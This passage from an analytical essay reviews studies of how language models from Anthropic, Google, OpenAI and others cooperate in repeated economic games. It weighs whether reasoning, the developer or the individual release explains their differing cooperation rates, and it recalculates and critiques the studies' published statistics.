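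Claude also differed from the other models in how its cooperation changed from round to round. The first three columns below show how often each model cooperated in three of the ten rounds. The last two show how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
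| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

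Every model could work out that nobody would be able to retaliate after round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round nine but in none of its 61 games in round ten. Affonso compares this with a 1982 model by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates to build a reputation and defects once the reputation has no further use. The Gemini 3 models' explanations fit the comparison, since they mentioned trust and reputation until round nine and then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect".

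Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 41 of 72 games in the last round. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake. But Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after a partner's defection, so the value would have to be something like returning a favour. The figures also fit a simpler reading, that Opus 4.6 merely copied its partner's last move and ignored the round number. In that case its cooperation rate wouldn't change between rounds nine and ten, and it barely changed. Affonso accepts that his design can't rule out that the Claude models aren't inclined to apply backward induction. Single-round games would test this better, because there is no earlier move to copy.

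Last-round play is also weaker evidence for the influence of developers in general than for Anthropic's. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in round ten just as the Gemini models did, so last-round defection doesn't distinguish Google's models. The figure of about 57 per cent applies to only three of the four frontier Claude models, because Sonnet 4.5's rate fell by almost half in the last round.

Affonso sorted the models into types by how they responded to a partner's previous move. He classed all six Claude models as strict reciprocators, which cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after the partner cooperates and less than 10 per cent after it defects. He classed the three Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, which meet the same test but cooperate less than 3 per cent of the time after the partner defects. The types only partly follow company lines, because he also classed GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1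 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3.5 Flash as strict reciprocators, though GPT-4.1 meets his definition of a grudge-holder.

The label is doubtful in any case. Tit for tat never cooperates immediately after a defection, but it isn't a grudging strategy, because it cooperates again once its partner does. To establish that the Gemini models were grudging, Affonso would need to find that they kept defecting after a partner had gone back to cooperating. Their lower cooperation rates after a partner cooperated are not clear evidence of this, because some of the shortfall comes from their tendency to defect in round ten whatever the partner had done.

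### The wording of the models' explanations

Affonso also tested whether models from one company explain their choices in similar words. He took 41,520 of the texts that accompanied the choices and represented each one by the words it contained, giving more weight to words that few other texts used. He then compressed the results and averaged them to give each model one position in a 384-dimensional space. He also placed the nine computer strategies in this space, using simple statements of their rules.

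A silhouette score measures whether a model's position is closer to its own company's models or to other companies' models. If a is the average distance to the company's other models and b is the average distance to other companies' models, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. It runs from −1 to 1. A model at an average distance of 0.2 from its company's other models and 0.4 from other companies' models would score 0.5.

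Anthropic's models scored 0.48 on average, meaning they were roughly half as far from one another as from other companies' models. OpenAI's averaged −0.60, so they were about two and a half times as far from one another as from other companies' models. The score across all developers was 0.001, which means no separation by developer. When Affonso left Anthropic out, models from the same company were, on average, as far apart as models from different companies.

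He presents this as a test of reasoning style, independent of the models' choices, but the two are hard to separate when the text explains the choice. A model that has decided to cooperate is likely to write "cooperate" and "mutual benefit", so OpenAI's models may be scattered partly because their cooperation rates vary. He also analyzed only the visible replies, not the separate reasoning of the models he ran as thinking models.

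The most informative case is Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku models, which wrote enough like the larger Claude models to receive positive scores but cooperated 30 points less. Anthropic's models evidently share a vocabulary, but it is a poor predictor of how much they cooperate.

### How much of the spread the developer explains

To support his claim that the developer matters most, Affonso cites a table of each company's averages and ranges. The table has no figures for size, reasoning or generation, and it doesn't show how much of the variation any factor accounts for. He explains that formal tests would be too weak to be useful with so few models per company.

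His published rates allow a rough calculation by the same method as the invented example of two companies. The 25 rates average 39.4 per cent, and their squared distances from that average add up to about 10,070. Replacing each model's rate with its developer's average reduces that sum to about 3,998. The developer therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the spread (3,998/10,070).

As with Li and Shirado's ten models, part of that 40 per cent is luck. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 6/24, or 25 per cent, on average. The usual adjustment subtracts this and rescales the remainder, giving (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 20 per cent. Guessing 39 per cent for every model would typically be wrong by about 20 points, and guessing each developer's average would still be wrong by about 18.

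Anthropic's six models contribute about 2,592 of the 3,998, and the developer's share depends heavily on which models are included.

| Models included | Number | Share the developer accounts for | Share random groups would account for | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Only companies with two or more models | 22 | 37% | 14% | 26% |
| All except Anthropic's | 19 | 11% | 28% | none |
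| Frontier models | 9 | 69% | 25% | 58% |
| Cheaper models | 16 | 26% | 40% | none |

The second row is the fairest test of Affonso's claim, because a company with a single model fits its own average perfectly and so provides no evidence that models from the same company resemble each other. The fourth row supports his claim most strongly. But without the four Claude models, the developer accounts for only 3 per cent of the spread among the five remaining frontier models.

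The cooperation rate may depend on the opponents, which differed between the two designs. The rate at which models cooperated after a partner cooperated depends less on the opponents. Repeating the calculation with that rate gives 46 per cent, or 28 per cent after adjustment, so the developer explains slightly more, but the conclusion is much the same.

The developer also does not clearly outrank the other factors, because dividing the models into a frontier group and a cheaper group explains the spread almost as well as dividing them among seven companies. The two-group division accounts for 36 per cent of the spread, while random groups of the same sizes would account for only 4 per cent. Some of that 36 per cent may come from the difference in opponents, since the frontier models never played GPT-5 Nano.

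How much of the spread reasoning explains depends on which models count as reasoning models. The three that Affonso lists as thinking models cooperated only slightly less than the rest, so that division accounts for 1 per cent of the spread. OpenAI also designed GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano to reason before answering, and adding them to the group raises the figure to 19 per cent. Google designed the three Gemini 3 models to reason too, and adding those as well lowers it to 6 per cent. Because the figure varies this much with the labels, his catalogue can't firmly establish whether the developer or reasoning explains more of the spread.

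The company averages in Affonso's summary also don't match the model-by-model figures. The summary gives Anthropic 55.2 per cent, but the plain average of Anthropic's six published rates is 60.2 per cent, and the average weighted by number of games is 46.8 per cent. OpenAI's and Google's averages are also slightly lower in the summary than in the model-by-model figures. Anthropic's average is higher than OpenAI's and Google's on all of these measures, though its weighted average is below the rate for Alibaba's single model. The mismatch matters because the summary is the only evidence Affonso cites for the claim about variance.

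### Comparing companies when reasoning is the same

A better test of the developer's influence is to compare models that reason in the same way. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both answered without a separate reasoning stage and faced the fixed strategies. Opus's overall cooperation rate was 18 percentage points higher, and in the last round it cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-4.1. Reasoning before the answer can't explain that difference.

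In Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Claude was the only reasoning version that usually cooperated, and DeepSeek-V3 was the only chat version that usually defected. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 also behaved differently in the last round of the 2026 reputation experiment, although both models reasoned. Both results suggest that the developer affects how selfishly a model plays, even among models that all reason.

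The cheaper models give less support to the claim that the developer sets the disposition. Affonso's three thinking models, from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, cooperated 39.3, 26.5 and 36.6 per cent of the time respectively. Claude again cooperated most, but its lead over DeepSeek's R1 was less than three percentage points. So the comparisons with reasoning held fixed are mostly evidence that the larger Claude models are unusual.

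### Alignment training as the proposed cause

Affonso attributes the models' similar skill at games to training on much the same mathematical and logical text, and their differences in cooperation to each company's later training. He suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI gives its models stronger and more consistent habits than the human feedback that other companies mainly rely on.

The models' word choices fit this account. Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus did. But models that cooperate for any reason would probably write more about fairness, so the word counts can't show that written principles caused the cooperation.

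The Haiku models fit this explanation less well. If constitutional AI produces cooperation, they should cooperate too, yet both cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI trained by other means. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent cooperative norms, so a company's training might have its full effect only in its larger models. That would make the explanation consistent with the Haiku results, but the developer alone would not predict how much a model cooperates.

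He admits that his data can't identify the cause. To identify it, a developer would have to train the same starting model with and without the written principles and have both versions play.

### Companies compared through the strategies their models write

Several other studies compare companies' models by asking them to write a complete strategy instead of choosing round by round. None holds reasoning fixed, but they show whether Claude, Gemini and GPT rank in the same order under a different method.

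*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (February 2026) reported that Gemini's strategies were less cooperative than those of two other models whenever the instructions asked for collective behaviour. In a public goods game with three partners, Gemini's typical strategy cooperated only if all three had cooperated in the previous round, while the other models' cooperated if at least one had. But when the instructions asked for selfish behaviour, Gemini's strategies cooperated far more than the others' until the final round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier run a tournament and also found distinct "strategic fingerprints" for models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

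Two further studies simulate evolution. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (May 2026), Zúñiga Bolívar had four models each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models turned these into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. He then simulated populations of 12 agents, four with each attitude, in which attitudes that earned more points tended to spread until only one was left. He ran the simulation 500 times for each condition and counted how often aggression took over.

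With the plainest instructions and equal starting numbers, aggression took over in 2 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the developer the strongest correlate of the outcomes, but he warns that the gap between Google's two models counts against treating the developer as a clean cause.

He finds larger differences when eight of the 12 agents start out aggressive, but his most dramatic comparison also changes the instructions. He compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65 per cent, reached when the prompt described the game as a real-world scenario, with Claude's 12 per cent under the plain prompt. Claude reached 32 per cent with the scenario prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 24 per cent with the plain one. Asking Claude to criticise and rewrite its own strategies raised its figure from 12 to 59 per cent,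 a bigger change than the gap between any two models given the same instructions.

This method also measures how well a model's cooperative strategies resist its aggressive ones, which is different from the model's willingness to cooperate. A model can do well because its aggressive strategies are ineffective. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026), a study of four Chinese companies, has an example. Aggression took over in only 1 per cent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose aggressive strategies never cooperated. The cooperative strategies retaliated, and the aggressive ones earned less than half as many points. This result is weak evidence of whether Qwen itself would cooperate.

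In the May study, each company's own model translated the strategies into programs, so a difference in coding skill could look like a difference in attitude. The August study removed this confound by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all of them. Aggression took over in 9 per cent of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.1, 2 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company is "the unit at which cooperative disposition is set", and groups Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggression and DeepSeek and GLM as vulnerable.

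The grouping depends on the prompt. With the real-world scenario, the figures were 13 per cent for DeepSeek and 18 per cent for Kimi, which reverses their order. The statistical tests show only that these particular sets of strategies perform differently, because all 500 runs reuse the same 75 strategies from each model. A second set from the same model might perform differently again.

The larger problem is that the study included only one model from each company. Differences among the four models are evidence about the companies only if each company's other models would have behaved the same way. Zúñiga Bolívar's own results from May give a reason to doubt that. The two Google models differed by 12 points on the same measure, while the four Chinese companies differed by only eight.

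## The case that each release has its own disposition

Both explanations so far assume that something carries over from one model to the next. If reasoning causes defection, next year's reasoning models should defect too. If the developer sets the disposition, its next model should play much like its last. The third explanation rejects both predictions. If each release has its own disposition, we can infer little about a company or its training method from one model's cooperation rate.

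Most of the evidence for this view also comes from Affonso. He argues that the developer predicts cooperation best, but that cooperation "shifts unpredictably" from one generation to the next, which limits how well knowing the developer can predict a new release's behavior.

### From one release to the next

The table pairs models in Affonso's study with the next release he tested in the same line. He used two designs, but both models in a pair went through the same one, so they faced the same kinds of opponent.

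| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | −11.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% | −32.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | −13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7% | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | −30.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% | +25.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | +20.2 |
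| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% | +28.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7% | −20.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 69.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70.9% | +1.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 70.4% | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5% | +1.1 |

Predicting that each later model will cooperate as often as its predecessor gives a typical error of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 23 for guessing 39 per cent every time, the average of all 25 models. Without the two Claude pairs, the predecessor is the worse predictor, with a typical error of 24 points against 20 for the fixed guess. There are only ten pairs, and five are from OpenAI, but outside Anthropic the study gives no reason to expect a new model to play like the last one.

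The trends Affonso draws from these figures are less secure. He describes OpenAI's cooperation as falling steadily from GPT-4o Mini's 50.3 per cent to GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 per cent, a 33-fold decline. But Nano is a smaller class of model than Mini, so this compares different sizes as well as different releases. From one Mini to the next, the rate fell eightfold, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent. Cooperation didn't fall steadily among OpenAI's full-size models, since GPT-5.4 regained most of what GPT-5.3 had lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a similar exception to Google's rise.

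He also warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". By his figures, defection would rise from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent of decisions, which is a little less than double. That is still a large change for anyone who had relied on the old model to negotiate.

The changes from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro are the best evidence that each release has its own disposition. Each pair is two large models from one company with neighbouring version numbers, and all four models played only against fixed computer strategies. The margins of error don't overlap in either pair. The models also differed in the first round, before their partners had done anything, with Gemini 3 Pro cooperating about 24 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso doesn't report first-round rates for the two OpenAI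 models, but his other figures imply about 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 60 per cent for GPT-5.3.

Anthropic's larger models are the exception, as their overall rates hardly moved. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 cooperated nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.5 in the last round, where cooperation can't bring any later reward. There are also only two pairs, both covering the step from version 4.5 to 4.6, so it's too early to call Anthropic's models stable.

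### How much of the gap comes from size

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and the four larger Claude models about 70 per cent. Affonso attributes the gap to model size, but Haiku also played against other cheap models, including GPT-5 Nano, while Opus played only against the fixed strategies.

Both Claude models mostly answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so the moves they faced matter a great deal. The published counts allow a rough correction. From the second round on, Opus 4.6's partner had just cooperated in 469 of 648 cases, or 72 per cent. Haiku's partner had just cooperated in 2,382 of 4,752 cases, or 50 per cent. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after a partner's cooperation and 5.1 per cent after a defection. With Opus's partners, it would therefore have cooperated

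0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent

of the time, instead of the 37 per cent it actually managed in those rounds. Opus managed 68 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from about 32 points to about 17, so the difference in partners' moves could account for nearly half of it. The same sum for two other companies gives the following rates.

| Larger model, rounds 2–10 | Smaller model, rounds 2–10 | Smaller model with the larger one's partner moves | Gap before | Gap after |
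|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: 68% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 37% | 51% | 32 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1: 50% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 35% | 45% | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: 53% | Gemini 3 Flash: 52% | 56% | 1 | −3 |

The correction probably goes too far, because partners' moves are partly answers to the model's own. Suppose one model opens with cooperation and another with defection, and both then always copy their partner's last move. Against tit for tat, which also copies, the first model gets ten rounds of mutual cooperation. The second model and its partner take turns defecting, so the second model cooperates in only five of the ten rounds. Because the two models respond identically to cooperation and to defection, the correction would give the second model the first one's cooperative partner and erase the gap, even though the gap came entirely from the second model's own opening move.

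The effect is visible in real play. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano faced the same line-up, but partners had just cooperated in 52 per cent of Mini's rounds and only 32 per cent of Nano's. Most of that difference must be the partners' response to Nano's defections. Some of the cooperation Opus met was likewise a response to its own play. Considering only the effect of opponents, the true gap between Haiku and Opus is therefore between 17 and 32 points.

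First rounds avoid the problem because no partner has moved yet. Opus cooperated in all of them, and Haiku's published figures imply that it cooperated in about 66 per cent. Opponents are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the designs also differ in their mix of games. If every model had met every fixed strategy, prisoner's dilemmas would make up about three-quarters of the frontier models' cooperation games and only about half of the cheaper models'. A model that cooperates less in public goods games than in prisoner's dilemmas would then look less cooperative in the cheaper group than in the frontier group. Affonso has published the full data, so anyone could settle this by comparing Haiku and Opus game by game against the same fixed strategies.

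Size seems to matter among OpenAI's smallest models. GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano are from the same generation and were tested with the same design, and Mini cooperated more than twice as often. After a partner had cooperated, Mini cooperated 62.9 per cent of the time and Nano 35.0 per cent. But in Google's third generation, the small and large models cooperated equally often. The rule that larger models cooperate more therefore holds for one or two companies and fails for another, so it is no better established than the rules about reasoning and developers.

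Small models don't always defect, either. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open-weight chat models. Each model played 100 rounds with one partner and 100 rounds with partners who, it was told, kept changing. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points a round, and a lone defector earned 4. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round. Google's Gemma 7B and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent. Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent of rounds) than with a fixed one (28 per cent). People in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, by contrast, cooperated less with changing partners (28.5 per cent) than with a fixed one (56.1 per cent).

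The prompt told the models to choose "only to maximize" their total points, so it did not encourage generosity. But Qwen's perfect record could mean very little. The models had to answer B for blue or Y for yellow, and the cooperative choice was blue, which the printed prompt lists first. A model that ignored the game and always wrote B would also have scored 100 per cent. Gao and Raffo ran each condition only once, on models that were already old by 2026 and have no reasoning stage. Their study can still show that very small models from different companies range from 28 to 100 per cent under one set of instructions, so small size alone does not explain a low rate like GPT-5 Nano's.

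### Which models reason by default

A release can also change whether a model reasons before it answers. Developers set a default, which applies unless the researcher chooses a setting. Affonso labels GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and the three Gemini 3 models as not thinking but reports no reasoning setting for them.

The companies' documentation contradicts those labels. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced the full-size, Mini and Nano versions together, with a new "minimal" setting that developers had to select to get answers "without extensive reasoning first". According to *ReasoningEffort type*, Microsoft's technical documentation for the setting, every OpenAI reasoning model before GPT-5.1 uses medium effort by default and has no option to switch reasoning off. If Affonso didn't change the setting, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano reasoned before every move.

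GPT-5.4, by contrast, would have answered directly, because OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* gives "none" as the default reasoning effort for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3 came between them and probably did the same.

Someone who believes that reasoning makes models selfish could therefore cite much of OpenAI's apparently unpredictable drift as evidence. The two OpenAI models that reasoned by default cooperated 6.3 and 1.5 per cent of the time, while none of the company's other six models fell below 15 per cent. Cooperation fell from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini and from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5 Nano, and both falls coincided with a switch from a chat model to a reasoning model. Affonso attributes GPT-5.4's recovery to its size, but under these defaults the model also went back to answering without reasoning.

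Reasoning doesn't explain all of the differences in cooperation between releases. Cooperation had already dropped by 12 points from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini, both of which are chat models. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated only 15.1 per cent of the time without any reasoning stage. The 25-point rise from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 was between two models that probably both answered directly. For the small models, 32 of the 44 points lost between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini came at the switch to reasoning. Those 32 points are a rough upper limit on reasoning's contribution, because OpenAI may have changed much else in GPT-5's training at the same time.

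Google's defaults point the other way. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that Gemini 3 models think by default, at the "high" level unless the developer chooses another. Yet Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than any of Google's earlier models in the study. Affonso reached Gemini 3 Flash through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models and may apply its own settings, so it's less certain that Google's default applied to that model. He ran the two Pro models through Google's own cloud service. Assuming Google's default applied there, both of them reasoned but still differed by 20 points, so whether a model reasons can't explain that difference.

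A direct test would need only one model. OpenAI's page *GPT-5.4 mini* lists reasoning settings for that later small model, from "none", the default, to "xhigh". Running the model in Affonso's games at "none" and "medium" would show how much of the GPT-5 collapse a small OpenAI model reproduces when only the reasoning setting changes.

### The same models at different stakes

The third explanation still assumes that each release has a measurable disposition. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested how far a model's generosity depends on the sum at stake. They took their instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in north-east India, in which people divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees and told the models that they already owned either nothing or 493 rupees.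 Ten models answered 150 times in each condition, giving only a number.

In the ultimatum game, the people in the 2011 experiment offered 24 per cent of the smallest stake and 12 per cent of the largest. The models' averages over all five stakes were as follows.

| Model, as the study labels it | Developer | Share given, dictator game | Share offered, ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 15% | 25% |
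| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 7% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 22% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 41% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | Moonshot | 35% | 5% |

Polachek and colleagues treat a higher offer in the ultimatum game as a sign of strategic reasoning, because a proposer who wants to keep as much as possible has to consider the risk of rejection. Five of the ten models passed: GPT-3.5 Turbo (at every stake but the largest), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose the models partly for their different reasoning abilities, but the results don't match those abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest chat model in the set, passed, while Kimi K1.5, which Moonshot trained to reason, failed.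 The models that reason before answering also varied in generosity. In the dictator game, R1 gave away nothing, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 22 per cent and Kimi gave 35 per cent.

The test is also a doubtful measure of reasoning, because a player who thinks an even split is right would offer half in both games and fail. Oddly, some models, including GPT-4, offered less when the partner could refuse, possibly because of the wording. Both prompts include the point that the smallest possible offer earns the proposer the most, but the ultimatum prompt adds a long argument that a sensible responder will accept anything above zero. Before one of its answers, R1 went back and forth in its written reasoning between this argument and an instruction to respond as a human would, and settled on 5 rupees out of 20. The study may have largely measured how models weigh two conflicting instructions.

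In the study by Polachek and colleagues, models from the same company differ as much as they do in Affonso's data. Google's two models offered 2 and 37 per cent in the ultimatum game. Anthropic's two gave 3 and 41 per cent in the dictator game, and these may be two of the models that cooperated almost equally often in Affonso's games. The paper's text refers to Opus 4.1, but its list of models gives the technical name of Opus 4.5. The text also refers to GPT-5.1 where the list gives the technical name of GPT-5. According to Microsoft, GPT-5 reasons by default and GPT-5.1 doesn't, so until someone establishes which of them produced the answers, the most generous proposer in the study could count as evidence about reasoning models or about chat models.

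Changing the stakes altered a single model's behaviour almost as much as switching models did. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in the dictator game at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but 20 per cent at 2,000 rupees and 35 per cent at 20,000. The model labelled GPT-5.1 in the study gave 46 per cent of the smallest stake, 13 per cent of 2,000 rupees and 47 per cent of the largest. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro made steadily smaller ultimatum offers as the stakes rose, as people did. No plausible attitude to money would make a model generous at 200 rupees, mean at 2,000 and generous again at 200,000.

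Changes in wording had effects of the same size. The ultimatum prompt already began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Polachek and colleagues estimate that repeating this request near the end raised Kimi's offers by about 30 percentage points and Opus's by about 21. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell, to exactly 30 per cent in all 1,500 of its answers. The behaviour of a single release therefore also depends on the prompt. A researcher comparing two releases has to use the same prompt, stakes and reasoning setting for both, and even then the ranking may hold only for that prompt.

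## What happens when only the reasoning changes

If reasoning makes models selfish, cooperation should fall when a researcher keeps the same model and changes only its reasoning. If selfishness depends instead on the developer or the release, cooperation should stay about the same.

Comparing an older chat model with a newer reasoning model can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two differ in too many other ways. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* acknowledges that its own models differ in training data, human feedback, scale and safety tuning as well as in reasoning. Turning a thinking mode on or off is the cleanest test. Changing the reasoning effort or the prompt is less clean, and comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is the least clean, because their weights differ.

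### Turning the thinking mode on and off

Affonso tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against the same range of opponents, with thinking mode off and on. With thinking on, Haiku's cooperation rate fell from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent and Gemini's from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. Each model played more than 500 cooperation games in each mode, enough to rule out a fall of more than about six percentage points in either model.

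The overall rates hide a small shift in when the models cooperated. The published counts of what each model did after its partner's moves imply how often it cooperated in the first round. (The same sum reproduces the first-round rates that Affonso does publish for other models to within about a point.)

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 (implied) | Rounds 2–10 (implied) | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
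|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | 39.8% | 66% | 37% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | 39.3% | 71% | 36% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 28.5% | 33% | 28% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 26.5% | 41% | 25% | 50.1% | 6.6% |

With thinking on, both models opened with cooperation slightly more often and then forgave defections slightly less often. This roughly fits a player who has noticed that the game lasts ten rounds and that partners can retaliate, rather than one who found the dominant strategy and stopped there.

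The null result could mean that the switch did nothing. Affonso doesn't report explicitly turning thinking off for the standard version of Gemini, so if that model thinks by default, it would have been thinking in both runs. But he found that thinking raised the scores for strategic depth in both models. Those scores come partly from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share. By backward induction, the best move is to take at once. So the models did reason better with thinking on, but they cooperated about as much as before.

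A more serious limit is that the runs without thinking still included some reasoning. Affonso collected 545,691 visible texts of at least 30 characters for the 826,990 decisions in his study, so the models often wrote a few sentences along with their choice. He therefore compared a little reasoning with a lot of it, and the small amount may already have had most of the effect.

Li and Shirado compared two models with thinking on and off in one-shot games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation barely fell with thinking on, while Qwen3-30B's fell to zero. Cooperation was therefore lower with thinking on in all four models, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if thinking had no effect. But the fall was small in three of them, including both Anthropic models. This fits the view that a company's training determines how much thinking matters, though two models are weak evidence.

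Qwen's collapse may not be purely an effect of reasoning either. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Alibaba built the switch that turns thinking on and off. The company trained its largest Qwen3 models on examples with and without thinking, then trained the smaller ones, including the 30-billion-parameter model, partly by having them imitate the large ones. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply, and Alibaba trained the model to answer directly after it. The empty section therefore signals which of two trained ways of replying the model should use. If the examples without thinking were mostly friendly conversation and those with thinking were mostly mathematics, Qwen could have learned to be generous without thinking and calculating with it.

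Li and Shirado could separate these possibilities by copying the reasoning that Qwen wrote with thinking on into the prompt with thinking off. If Qwen then defected, the content of the reasoning would explain the defection. If it kept contributing, the difference would come from how Alibaba trained the two modes.

### More effort from the same model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini in their 15-round game with rewards and punishments. Contributions rose from low to high effort, whereas they should have fallen if more reasoning meant more selfishness.

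| Reasoning effort | Average contribution, of 20 tokens | Contributions of 15 or more | Contributions of 5 or fewer (free-riding) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 0% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 10.7% | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.57 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 37.0 |

The researchers ran the high-effort setting only once, with seven copies of o3-mini making 105 decisions in total. Almost none of these decisions were close to the average contribution. Copies gave at least 15 tokens in 69 of them, 5 or fewer in 31, and an amount in between in only 5. Average contributions alone would suggest that more effort makes o3-mini more generous, while free-riding alone would suggest the opposite. We can't safely draw either conclusion from one game in which every copy reacted to the others.

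The earnings are odder. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so copies that contributed 12.57 tokens on average should have earned about 47.5 a round. They earned 37.0, which is less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The missing 10.5 tokens must have gone on punishments. By the same sum, punishment cost each copy about 5 tokens a round at medium effort and 2 at low effort. (GPT-4o never punished, and it earned almost exactly what its contributions predict.)

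At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini seems to have contributed more to the pot and spent more on punishing other players. A purely selfish player would do neither, unless it expected to gain from the punishment later. But at every effort setting, o3-mini contributed less than OpenAI's chat models did in the same game, so most of the effect of reasoning, or of reasoning training, could already be present at low effort.

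### Asking for reasoning, with and without a history

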